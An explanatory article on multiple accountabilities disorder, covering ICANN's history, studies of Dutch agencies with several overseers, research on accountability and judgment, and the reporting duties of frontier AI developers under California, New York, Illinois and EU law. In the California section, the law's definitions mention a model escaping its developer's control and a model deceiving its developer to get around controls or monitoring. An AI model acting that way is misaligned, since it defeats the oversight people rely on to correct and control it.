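# Multiple accountabilities disorder in overlapping frontier AI oversight

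## What multiple accountabilities disorder is

In the study of public administration, multiple accountabilities disorder is a failure in which an organization facing conflicting demands for accountability swings between them and satisfies none. Jonathan Koppell introduced the term in *Pathologies of Accountability* (2005) to explain the early troubles of ICANN, the corporation that runs the internet's address directory.

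Koppell argued that adding an overseer (any body to which an organization must explain its conduct or has agreed to explain it) can make the organization less answerable when its overseers expect incompatible things. The idea is puzzling at first, because people usually treat accountability as something an organization can only have too little of. Koppell observed that hardly anyone complains that an agency is too accountable.

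Scholars had disagreed about how many lines of accountability government needs long before that. Carl Friedrich argued in 1940 that modern administration had outgrown a single chain of command and also needed professional norms and additional mechanisms. Herman Finer answered in 1941 that officials stay answerable only under a clear hierarchy with real penalties. Schillemans and Bovens, in *The Challenge of Multiple Accountability*, treat the dispute as unresolved and point out that the two men meant different things by accountability.

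### Accountability as a relation

Mark Bovens gives a usefully narrow definition of accountability, as a relation between an actor and a forum (the academic word for an overseer). The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

The process has three phases. In the information phase the actor gives an account of what it did. In the debating phase the overseer asks for more, and the actor answers and defends itself. In the consequences phase the overseer approves or condemns, and it may impose a sanction, ranging from formal disapproval to fines to closing the organization down. An organization that publishes a report nobody questions has completed only the information phase.

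### Koppell's five meanings

Koppell started from the confusion that Bovens's definition tries to avoid. People who demand accountability may want quite different things, and Koppell sorted them into five, each of which comes down to a question about the organization:

- *Transparency*: did it reveal the facts about what it did?
- *Liability*: did it face consequences for how it performed?
- *Controllability*: did it do what its principal, the person or body entitled to direct it, wanted?
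- *Responsibility*: did it follow the rules? These include laws and also professional norms, such as the ethics codes that an article from the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy gives as an example.
- *Responsiveness*: did it meet the needs of the people it serves?

Transparency and liability correspond roughly to Bovens's information and consequences phases. Responsibility and responsiveness are closer to standards of good conduct, which an organization could meet without an overseer.

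The same act can make an organization do well on one question and badly on another. Koppell raised the case of a principal whose demand conflicts with the organization's legal mandate, where obedience counts for controllability and against responsibility. *Seeking Accountability in a M.A.D. World* (Smith and Kurpierz, 2020), written from experience with school finance, describes a more everyday conflict in which parents and staff want both a quick response and full disclosure, but a thorough account takes time.

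### ICANN between its overseers

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) manages the domain name system, which lets one computer find another by name instead of by number. The system depends on a single root, the top of a hierarchy of names that the whole internet shares. ICANN can keep a name off the internet by refusing or removing it. In *A Constitutional Solution for Internet Governance*, Weber and Gunnarson (2012) consider this power at least as coercive as a government's power over broadcast licenses.

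Before ICANN, Jon Postel of the University of Southern California did much of this work with a very small staff, alongside volunteer standards bodies. As the internet grew, these loose groups fell into dispute with the US government and with Network Solutions, which held the contract for ".com". The Clinton administration considered taking over the system but decided to let the private sector lead. In November 1998 the Department of Commerce agreed that ICANN, a new Californian nonprofit corporation, would take on the technical management.

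Palfrey (2004), in *The End of the Experiment*, traces the trouble to this founding. The founders agreed that ICANN should be a private corporation, represent global interests and make its management decisions in the open, but these principles proved "mutually exclusive." The result mixed a corporation, where a board decides; a technical standards body, where volunteers argue until they reach consensus; and a government agency, where officials give public notice, take comments and try to represent everyone affected. Mueller (2009), in *ICANN, Inc.*, still found all three in ICANN's procedures a decade after the founding.

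ICANN faced conflicting demands from several groups. It drew its authority from an agreement with the Department of Commerce, which wanted a stable system. Users and their advocates wanted a say in decisions and a vote in board elections. Businesses and network operators wanted a body that could get things done. Several foreign governments objected to one country's control over a global resource. Legal critics in the United States argued that if the Department was making policy through ICANN, it was evading the procedures that bind federal agencies. They also argued that the government had unconstitutionally given regulatory power to a private body if ICANN was independent.

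ICANN at first favored the users. It opened its meetings and ran public comment forums, and in the fall of 2000 it held a worldwide online election for five of its nineteen directors. More than 76,000 people registered to vote. Palfrey doubts that the comments changed many important decisions, but ICANN did give up real power by holding the election.

Less than a year and a half later, ICANN's leadership took the opposite approach. In ICANN's *President's Report* (2002), M. Stuart Lynn called the organization "overburdened with process" and reported that many key stakeholders saw it as a debating society. Lynn wrote that its mission included "no mandate to innovate new institutions of global democracy". He proposed a board of fifteen trustees, with five nominated by governments and none elected by users.

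*Board Takes Feedback on ICANN Reform* (Wagner, 2002) reported that more than 500 people filled the open forum at ICANN's Bucharest meeting on June 27, 2002, the eve of the board's vote. The board then endorsed a reform plan that gave users an advisory committee with no vote. Jamie Love, who took part in one of the email lists where users protested, said members would be no more than a "volunteer focus group" for the staff, according to Internet News' *Directors Approve Lynn Reform*. That December, new bylaws ended the experiment with elected directors.

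Few of the parties were satisfied. One of the elected directors had demanded transparency that year by suing ICANN for refusing to share corporate records. Members of the US Congress kept calling for reviews of ICANN's structure and mission. The General Accounting Office, which audits for Congress, criticized its progress on protecting the root servers, the machines at the top of the directory. In October 2002 an attack cut off seven of the thirteen root servers. By 2003 Brazil, China, India, South Africa and Saudi Arabia were pressing for a United Nations role.

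### How well the case fits

These events broadly resemble what Koppell described. He wrote, in a passage quoted by Schillemans and Bovens, that an organization with the disorder sometimes stresses the directives of its principals and at other times turns to its "customers", "pleasing no one while trying to please everyone". ICANN courted its users in 2000 and governments and operators in 2002, and had angry critics in every group.

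The details fit Koppell's account less neatly, because he describes repeated swings and the 2002 change was one large reversal. ICANN did change its rules often, though. Mueller counts at least two changes to the bylaws a year over its first decade. Lynn also blamed a shortage of money and the absence of essential participants, including most of the operators of national domains such as ".ca". Either problem could have crippled even an organization with a single, consistent overseer.

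Mueller's diagnosis is close to the opposite of Koppell's. ICANN had no members who could vote out its board and no competitor that dissatisfied users could switch to, and outside legal supervision was weak. People did have voice, the chance to comment and take part. Mueller argues that ICANN expanded participation because doing so conferred legitimacy while leaving the board free to ignore what it heard. Weber and Gunnarson likewise attribute the problem to the lack of any mechanism that binds the board to its commitments. On this reading, hardly any of ICANN's many audiences had power over it, so the consequences phase was mostly missing.

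Both diagnoses could be partly right, since an organization can receive many incompatible demands and be bound by none of them. But the remedy for Koppell's is to sort out the demands, while the remedy for Mueller's is to give somebody the power to enforce them.

In *Linking Governance and Performance*, Lee (2008) traced three of ICANN's decisions, including a 2006 legal settlement with the company that ran ".com" and one on an application for a ".xxx" domain. Lee concluded that one value, stability, had shaped ICANN's overall path, and that technical experts and governments had captured ICANN on particular issues. If so, the swinging may have occurred mainly in ICANN's first few years.

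### Number, conflict and meaning

The phrase "multiple accountabilities" runs together three conditions that can occur separately.

An organization under multiple accountability answers to several overseers for the same conduct, whether or not they want the same thing. Often they do want the same thing. For example, nearly everyone with a claim on ICANN wanted internet addresses to keep working, so on that point another overseer would have added paperwork but no conflicting demands.

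Conflicting accountability is narrower, covering only cases where the overseers' demands cannot all be fully met at once. The quarrel between Washington and the governments that wanted a United Nations role was one such case. Both sides had controllability in mind but disagreed about who should have control.

Different meanings of accountability can conflict even when there is only one overseer. For example, a regulator can ask a company to act fast but also to document everything before acting. ICANN's founding principles combined a private board's authority with openness and representation, so they contained such a conflict before any foreign government or user group complained.

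Koppell originally claimed that conflicting expectations, arising from different ideas of what accountability is, make an organization less effective. He did not claim that having many overseers is harmful in itself. ICANN had all three conditions at once, so we cannot tell from its history which of them did the damage. The distinction also affects how to respond. Koppell's remedy, as Smith and Kurpierz summarize it, is for people to say precisely which sort of accountability they want, discuss why it suits the situation, and accept what they give up by choosing it. Merging two regulators would not help with such a conflict if the merged regulator still held both expectations.

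Multiple accountabilities disorder occurs when conflicting demands knock an organization off course. Schillemans and Bovens list several other problems with multiple accountability, all of which can occur while the organization keeps a steady course. Reports and hearings take up the time of senior people, who have the least to spare. Overseers may cancel one another out, leaving the organization freer than before and able to ally itself with whichever is most sympathetic. The political scientist Robert Keohane suggested that a shrewd organization might multiply its overseers for this reason. The extra accountability may also be a ritual with no effect.

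### A hypothesis with a mechanism

Multiple accountabilities disorder arises when overseers hold an organization to standards it cannot meet all at once, and no one with authority over all the overseers ranks those standards. The managers therefore attend to whichever demand is most pressing. Meeting it undoes some of what they did for another overseer, who then complains, and the managers shift to that overseer's demand. Over time the core work suffers, and each overseer has a fair grievance.

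Put this way, the idea can be tested. An organization with the disorder should shift its effort back and forth between overseers as their pressure shifts, and all of them should become less satisfied. An organization would not have the disorder if it consistently favored one overseer, however angry the others became, or if it met every demand at great expense.

Koppell used ICANN as an illustration, and one case can only make a mechanism plausible. ICANN was four years old, short of money and unlike almost any other institution, and no similar body with consistent overseers existed for comparison. Multiple accountabilities disorder is best treated as a hypothesis about what conflicting accountability can do. Later researchers have tested parts of it on public agencies.

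### Frontier AI developers

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies now answer to the European Union and to California, New York and Illinois, whose laws each set their own threshold for which companies count. They also answer by agreement to government testers in the United Kingdom and the United States, and have made commitments at international summits.

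Much of what developers owe takes the form of three documents. A safety framework sets out how the developer assesses, limits and accepts severe risks from its models. A model report, called a "transparency report" in US state laws, covers one model's risks and safeguards, and the developer files or publishes it around release. An incident report notifies an authority of a serious AI-related event within a set time. All three belong to Bovens's information phase, and whether debate and consequences follow depends on the overseer who receives them.

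Koppell based his theory on public and semi-public bodies, and it may not apply to frontier AI developers. A public agency takes its purpose largely from its overseers, so when they disagree, they are disagreeing about what the agency is for. A frontier developer has its own commercial purpose. It also faces pressure from investors and from customers who can leave, which Mueller found missing at ICANN. Its commercial purpose might keep a developer steady under conflicting demands, or it might tempt the developer to give each overseer the least demanding account that overseer will accept. Much depends on whether a developer that reports to regulators in Brussels, Sacramento, Albany and Springfield faces demands it cannot jointly meet, or mostly writes the same account four times.

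## What studies of public agencies with several overseers found

Most of the evidence on organizations with several overseers comes from public agencies, much of it from the Netherlands. Researchers have found overstretched senior staff and some blame-shifting. They have not found an agency that alternated between trying to satisfy different overseers until it satisfied none of them, although few of their studies could have detected one.

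### Five Dutch agencies with a second overseer

From the late 1980s, the Dutch government gave a number of large agencies a second overseer, a board of commissioners like those that supervise managers in large companies. The agencies carry out public tasks at arm's length from a ministry, which had weakened the minister's control, and the boards were meant to remedy this. The ministry picks the commissioners, but they may neither seek nor accept instructions.

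Schillemans and Bovens studied the land registry, the forest authority, the vaccine institute and two social security bodies. The smallest employed about 400 people and the largest almost 20,000. The boards of the land registry and the forest authority could hire and fire managers and set the budget, while the other three boards had mostly advisory powers. They drew on about 90 interviews with managers, commissioners and ministry officials, and on agendas, minutes and letters to parliament.

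Other scholars had predicted seven kinds of harm from multiple accountability, and Schillemans and Bovens looked for all of them.

| Predicted harm | What they found |
|---|---|
| Conflicting expectations | More expectations, which managers balanced without much difficulty |
| Costs in money and time | Little money, but a strain on senior staff |
| Negativism, where overseers compete to find fault | None |
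| Blame games | Yes, between ministries and boards |
| Multiple accountabilities disorder | None |
| Loss of control over the agency | Weak signs |
| Symbolic accountability | Some, since ministries could overrule the boards |

Board fees came to around 100,000 euros a year, less than a sixth of what the executives earned, and the boards mostly read documents that the agency had prepared anyway. Time was scarcer than money, because only the most senior officials could deal with a board and they said they had too little time for it. One board secretary said some documents "come around three times", once each for the agency's own managers, the ministry and the board, which each wanted the information in a particular form. This repetition would have been a burden even if the ministry and the board had agreed about everything.

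Ministries and agencies blamed each other. Three of the five agencies got into public political trouble during the research, and ministries sometimes let an agency's board take the criticism. One ministry official admitted that a board had been blamed in a letter to parliament for something that "really was not their fault". Boards and managers blamed ministries for writing overcomplicated laws and cutting budgets.

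The boards' influence is harder to judge. Nearly all interviewees called the boards important, but none could give a convincing example of a decision that a board had changed. The boards may have had little effect, or they may have influenced decisions early, in conversations that left no trace in the final decision, as some interviewees suggested.

Schillemans and Bovens attribute the absence of the disorder to the overseers' unequal power. The ministry was much stronger than the board and won every conflict that the researchers found. In one case, an agency felt that its ministry was forcing it into a risky investment. The board, which had to approve the investment, clearly opposed it but approved it anyway. Managers in this position have little reason to alternate between the overseers' demands, because they know whose will prevail.

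The interviews suggest another explanation. The boards judged the agencies largely by the agencies' own plans and usually sided with them against the ministry. "I am not here to help the minister," one commissioner said. An overseer that adopts an organization's goals will seldom demand something the organization cannot deliver. Since all five agencies had both a dominant ministry and a friendly board, the study cannot separate the two explanations. A better test would include an agency with two demanding overseers of equal rank.

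### Agency heads in seven countries

In *Conflictual Accountability*, Schillemans, Overman and colleagues (2021) asked the heads of national agencies in seven countries how often their overseers disagree, which evidence from five agencies in one country cannot show. The countries were Australia, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. They sent 1,096 invitations between May and December 2017 and received 496 complete responses. The response rate was 45 percent overall, 28 percent in the United Kingdom and 60 percent in Denmark. In three of the countries, they compared the agencies that answered with those that did not and found no significant difference in agency size or the gender of the agency head.

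Each agency head named the agency's most important policy task and rated how much 18 possible overseers mattered to it. Almost every head rated the parent ministry highest and most of the others as fairly relevant. The researchers had expected some agencies to have a few relevant overseers and others to have many.

The heads then said whether these overseers held mostly similar or mostly different views about the task. Few answers fell in the middle. Slightly more than half of the heads saw their overseers as broadly in agreement, and slightly less than half saw them as divided. Heads of large agencies and of agencies with regulatory tasks reported more division.

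This suggests that having many overseers is not enough to produce the disorder. If it were, nearly every agency in the sample should have it, yet these countries score near the top on many measures of public-sector performance.

The question about views is a fairly weak test of conflict, however, because an agency can satisfy two overseers who hold different views on a policy. Conflicting accountability in the strict sense is probably less common than the survey's figure of "about half".

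Agency heads who saw their overseers as divided differed from other heads on four measures of behavior. The last column of the table gives partial eta squared for each measure, calculated from the paper's F statistics. This is the share of variation associated with perceived conflict among overseers, after excluding the variation explained by the control variables.

| Where overseers held different views | p-value | Share of variation |
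|---|---|---|
| The ministry sent more senior people to formal meetings | below 0.001 | about 4% |
| The agency head put more weight on understanding all sides of an issue | 0.001 | about 2.5% |
| The agency head met outside stakeholders more often | 0.034 | about 1% |
| The ministry asked the agency for information more often | 0.035 | about 1% |

Schillemans and colleagues report a partial eta squared of .043 for the four measures combined, or about 4 percent of the variation. The other statistics they report for the same test imply about 6 percent. Either way, the effect is small, and most of the differences between agencies have other causes. The two weakest results would fail the stricter threshold that some statisticians apply when a study tests four outcomes.

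The researchers think the ministry was trying to tighten control, and that agency heads held the extra meetings with outsiders to build their own support. They are more hopeful about the heads' wish to understand all sides, which in theory leads to better-informed decisions, though the survey did not measure whether the decisions were any better. The heads who reported conflict described more meetings and more effort to inform themselves, but not paralysis.

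These findings rest on one person's account in each agency, given at one time. The heads reported on the ministry's behavior as well as their own, and a head who feels caught between overseers may be quicker to notice the ministry's questions. Cause and effect could also be reversed, if close attention from a minister makes a head feel that overseers disagree. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. They suspect that political prominence explains much of the pattern, because a prominent agency attracts both disagreement and senior attention.

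A single survey also cannot show whether an organization changes course over time. Detecting Koppell's disorder would require repeated measurements and responses from the overseers, whom this study did not question.

### Separating number from conflict

Having several overseers and facing conflicting demands usually occur together. Aleksovska and Schillemans (2022), in *Dissecting multiple accountabilities*, separated them in an experiment to test whether each affects how a regulator copes. They gave 270 Dutch regulators a vignette, a short, realistic description of a situation at work.

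The number of overseers and conflict between them both affected how likely the regulators were to seek help and to procrastinate, but conflict had the stronger effect. This is the most direct evidence that conflicting accountability is a bigger problem than multiple accountability, though it does not rule out multiple accountability as a problem.

Aleksovska and Schillemans also point out that a single overseer can make conflicting demands. For example, according to Schillemans and Bovens, parliament ordered the Dutch forest authority to maintain a nature reserve without human intervention. When cattle and wild horses died there in cold winters, members of parliament and environmental groups attacked the authority for letting it happen, and the authority had to explain the deaths to its minister. Removing the authority's other overseers would not have resolved this contradiction.

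Of the two behaviors in the experiment, seeking help may improve a regulator's decision, while procrastinating only delays it. People may also respond differently to an imagined case than they would if their careers depended on the outcome. The experiment was also limited to individuals, whereas an organization can assign a separate team to each overseer. That may spare any one employee the conflict but leave the organization with two incompatible promises.

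### A regulator that made use of disagreement

The forest authority's board did help with the problem of the dead animals. It accepted the policy of leaving nature alone and pressed the authority to explain that policy better to the public, while the minister asked why the animals had died. Together, the two overseers covered more of the problem than either did alone.

A study of emergency care examines how this can work in more detail. The National Health Care Institute, a Dutch regulator, promotes quality standards that describe what good care requires. Patients' groups, care providers and insurers normally write a standard together, and the Institute checks that they followed the procedure. If they cannot agree by a deadline, the Institute can take over and ask a council of independent experts to write the standard.

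The Institute had to promote the quality, affordability and accessibility of care, but it could not maximize all three in the national standard for emergency care, which was in development from 2015 to 2020. Policymakers had long favored fewer and larger emergency departments, hoping to improve quality and cut costs. The number of departments fell from 105 in 2010 to 87 in 2016, and people began to ask whether patients in some regions could still reach one.

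*Beyond Arm's Length* (van de Sande, 2023) describes how the researchers followed the process from May to September 2019 through observation, interviews and documents. The Institute answered to the ministry above it and to the groups representing patients, providers and insurers. Such groups usually cannot punish a regulator themselves, but they can take a complaint to the ministry or the media, which gives the ministry a reason to intervene.

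The resulting article, *Incorporating Public Values Through Multiple Accountability*, concludes that having many overseers made the Institute less efficient but enabled it to deal with the conflicting values. The reasoning is that each overseer presses for what it cares about most, which makes it hard for a regulator to pursue one value and neglect the others.

The finding is plausible, but it comes from one decision at one agency, with no similar decision under fewer overseers for comparison. The Institute also paid for the research, and van de Sande worked in its offices about one day a week for nearly four years. This arrangement gave the researchers an unusually close view of the Institute, but may also have made them more sympathetic to it.

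Unlike most organizations under pressure, the Institute also had the legal power to set the standard itself, after hearing all the groups, when they could not agree. This gave the regulator the final decision, at least formally, as the ministry had in the five agencies. Overseers may be more useful as critics when someone can settle their disagreements.

### When answering to someone improves judgment

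These studies treat the organization or its head as the unit of analysis, but individual people have to explain themselves to overseers. Psychologists have tested how expecting to do so affects a person's thinking. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and found that accountability can reduce bias, have no effect on it or increase it, depending on the ground rules.

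Philip Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. Accountability makes people more self-critical only if they expect, before they decide, to answer to an audience they respect and whose views they do not know. They must also feel no pressure to justify what they said or did earlier.

An experiment by Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, helps explain why. It tested a model in which people cope in one of three ways:

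- *Conformity*: people who know what the audience thinks, and have not yet committed themselves, take the easy course and say something the audience will accept.
- *Complexity*: people who do not know what the audience thinks consider more sides of the question and look for weaknesses in their own view.
- *Bolstering*: people who have already committed themselves collect arguments for what they did.

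Bolstering is the form of defensive justification that should worry an overseer most, because it can look like a thorough answer. Someone who bolsters may give many good reasons without ever having seriously considered that they might be wrong.

Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, describe experiments in which accountability improved people's judgment and others in which it made it worse. In some, accountable people took contrary evidence more seriously and gave better-calibrated probabilities, so that things they called 70 percent likely happened closer to 70 percent of the time. In others, they became more defensive, put more resources into failing projects or let irrelevant details distract them. Hall (2015) lists further harms, including flawed performance evaluations and more stereotyping by age.

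Aleksovska, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen (2019) reported more encouraging results in a later and larger review, *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*. They summarized 266 experiments from articles published between 1970 and 2016 and found that accountability has many desirable effects on how individuals decide and behave. They caution that the results do not always transfer to public administration, where the overseer is often an institution and the relationship lasts for years.

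The experiments offer a possible reason why disagreement among overseers might sometimes help. A manager with one overseer can simply adopt that overseer's opinion if it is well known, but one whose overseers disagree may have to think the question through. That would fit the survey's finding that agency heads in this position care more about understanding all sides. But a manager who has already decided may just write a different defense of the same decision for each overseer.

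### What carries over to AI companies

Of these findings, the psychological ones probably apply best to AI developers, because people write a developer's reports whatever its legal form. The findings suggest that a developer that has to explain its reasoning before deciding to release a model may change its mind, whereas staff who write the explanation after the decision are more likely to defend it. When a law specifies what a report must contain, staff also know what their audience wants and can more easily conform to it.

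The distinction between having many overseers and having overseers with conflicting demands should also apply to AI developers. A developer whose overseers all want the same facts has to prepare several versions of one document, which is tedious but gives the company no reason to change course.

The results for agency behavior are a less certain guide to how companies will behave, because a company can save money or protect a product by giving a regulator an incomplete account, while an agency head has little to gain financially from doing the same to a ministry. Tetlock and Mellers describe how the food company H. J. Heinz paid its division managers a bonus only if earnings rose from the previous year. The managers delivered steady growth by changing the timing of shipments and paying early for services they had not yet received, which harmed the company as a whole. Heinz was overseeing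 its own employees and had access to its own books, so an outside regulator that ties money to a reported figure should expect at least as much manipulation.

The land registry had no competitors, so it could take an extra month to reconcile the demands of its board and its ministry without losing customers. A frontier developer that waits while it works out how to satisfy two regulators may see a competitor release first, so it has a stronger motive to choose the quickest acceptable answer. Delay is not always a fault in this setting, though, because an overseer worried about a dangerous model might welcome a postponed release.

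A developer can also keep a model out of a market whose rules it finds too demanding, or release it there later, while the forest authority cannot decline to manage Dutch forests. The option to withhold or delay a model gives a developer some bargaining power over its overseers and gives them a reason to keep their demands modest.

The largest difference is in whether one overseer outranks the others. Schillemans and Bovens found no disorder where a ministry stood above the other overseer and could settle any dispute between them. Congress could settle disputes among California, New York and Illinois by passing a federal law that overrides theirs. No legislature or court has authority over both the European Union and the United States, and a testing agreement with the British government does not override either one's laws. ICANN, whose control several governments disputed, was closer to this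 situation than any of the Dutch agencies were.

When overseers have no common superior, a developer that receives incompatible demands from them has to rank them itself. It might rank them by the size of the fines they can impose or the value of the markets they regulate, and then stick to that ranking. Its behavior would then be consistent, but the lowest-ranked overseers would get whatever effort was left.

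## The reports frontier developers owe, and to whom

Four laws require frontier developers to report on severe risks from their models. California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act already apply, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. Developers have also promised to publish or share much of the same information.

The table covers the laws and promises as of December 2026. It measures models in operations, the arithmetic steps used to train them.

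| Arrangement | Covered developers | What they file or publish, and when | Recipients | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (law) | Those training models with over 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, reviewed yearly; transparency report by release; internal-use summary every three months; incident report within 15 days | Public; Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
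| New York RAISE Act (law from January 2027) | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same four documents, but incident reports within 72 hours; disclosure statement every two years | Public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 (law from January 2027) | Frontier developers; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Transparency and incident reports; from 2028, safety framework and yearly audit | Public; state emergency agency; attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
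| EU AI Act (law) | Providers of general-purpose models; more duties, as a rule, above 10²⁵ operations | Notice of each such model within two weeks; summary of training content; serious incidents without undue delay | AI Office; public | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU Code, safety chapter (optional route to compliance) | Signatories | Safety framework; model report by release; incident reports within 2 to 15 days | AI Office | None of its own, but the Act's fines apply |
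| Seoul commitments (promise) | 20 companies | Safety framework | Public; home governments for sensitive details | None |
| Hiroshima framework (promise) | Any organization that volunteers | Answers to a questionnaire, updated yearly | OECD, which publishes them | None |
| UK testing (promise) | Developers that agree | Access to models, often before release | AI Security Institute | None |
| US federal testing (promise) | Developers of the top models | Access up to 30 days before release | Federal government | None under the order |

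### California

California enacted SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect the following January. *California SB 53* (2025), in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total, so a company that builds heavily on an existing model can cross the threshold. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has considerably more obligations.

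The law is about catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

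A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers ten topics, including how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of unreleased models, and how it manages risks from using models inside the company. It must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and a justification.

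The developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, but the state can fine it for failing to follow them. This turns the developer's policy into something like a legal standard. It also gives the developer a reason to write cautious, general commitments that it can be sure of keeping.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer's report could fit on one page because it only has to give the developer's website and a way to contact it, along with the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators took part and what else it did to follow its framework. It can include this information in a system card, the longer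 technical document that developers commonly publish with a model.

Developers may redact trade secrets and details whose disclosure would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

A developer owes no transparency report for a model it uses only internally, because the duty begins when outsiders get access. A large developer does send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It sends these summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the Office in writing. The public cannot obtain them through a records request.

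Developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the same Office within 15 days of discovering it. The law recognizes four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

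If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation in court, but only from large developers. A smaller frontier developer that fails to publish a transparency report or to report an incident breaks the law without facing this penalty.

The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, and from 2027 it will send the governor and the legislature a yearly summary with the companies' names removed. SB 53 does not require the Office to review the internal-use summaries, and does not expressly authorize it to question a developer about them. In Bovens's terms, the law provides for information and, through the attorney general, consequences, but hardly any debate.

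Employees are another source of information for the state. If staff who work on critical safety risks tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a substantial danger or a breach of the law, the developer may not punish them for it. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such concerns, send monthly updates to the person who raised the concern, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

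### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The final version is much closer to California's law than the earlier text was. The New York State Senate bill has the same thresholds, ten safety framework topics and transparency report contents as California's law. Large developers also owe New York an internal-use summary every three months, unless the state agrees to another schedule.

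A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has.

These reports go to the Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust office (DIGIT), a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. DIGIT opened a registration portal on November 10, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Large developers must register by January 1, 2027.

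Developers register by filing a disclosure statement, a requirement with no equivalent in SB 53. The statement gives the company's names and addresses, three contacts for official inquiries and its major owners. A privately held company must list everyone who holds a stake of 5 percent or more or held one in the past five years, while a publicly traded company lists only holders of 50 percent or more. The developer renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the details change materially or the model changes owners.

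A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement. On paper this is the strictest rule in the act, because it makes filing a condition of doing business, but the penalty for not filing is only $1,000 a day. Over a year that is $365,000, less than 0.1% of revenue for even the smallest company that must register.

The department also divides the cost of administering the act among large developers. That could give DIGIT steadier funding than an agency that competes for money in the state budget.

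For more serious breaches, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. As in California, these penalties apply only to large developers. EconoTimes reports that on November 17, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act, and that hiring for it is still underway.

New York's reporting duties may grow without another vote in the legislature, because DIGIT can write rules that add requirements. The act's examples are providing information after an incident and delivering safety frameworks to the office. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposal that would go much further, with independent audits by state-licensed auditors and possible limits on computing power, but the proposal is not law.

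### Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in early July 2026. The act closely follows California's and New York's laws. Its main addition is an independent audit, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls the first that any US state has required of frontier developers.

Illinois's frontier AI law takes effect in two stages. Disclosure and whistleblower duties apply from January 1, 2027, and the safety framework and audit requirements follow a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). As in California, developers with more than $500 million in revenue have more duties than others. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and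 the attorney general share oversight. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) adds that only the attorney general can enforce the law, and that the maximum penalties are the same as in New York.

Each year a large developer must hire an auditor with expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflict of interest. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the developer published in redacted form. The auditor then assesses the developer's internal controls and whether it substantially complied with the law. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted audit report and send them to the emergency agency and the attorney general, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety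 Measures Act*.

This is the only one of the three state laws that requires an outsider to check the company's account against its internal records. But the auditor checks compliance with a framework the developer wrote, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year. The auditor could still catch a company that publishes a demanding framework and then ignores it.

Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard in practice, because frontier developers offer their models across the country and are unlikely to keep separate safety practices for each state.

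### The European Union

The AI Act applies to every provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. Providers of the most advanced models have further duties. The Act presumes a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. A provider can try to rebut this presumption, and the European Commission can add models trained with fewer operations.

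The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply for those models.

Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Article 55 requires the provider to test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, keep the model secure and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. The provider must also publish a summary of the model's training content, keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office and give information to companies that build products on the model.

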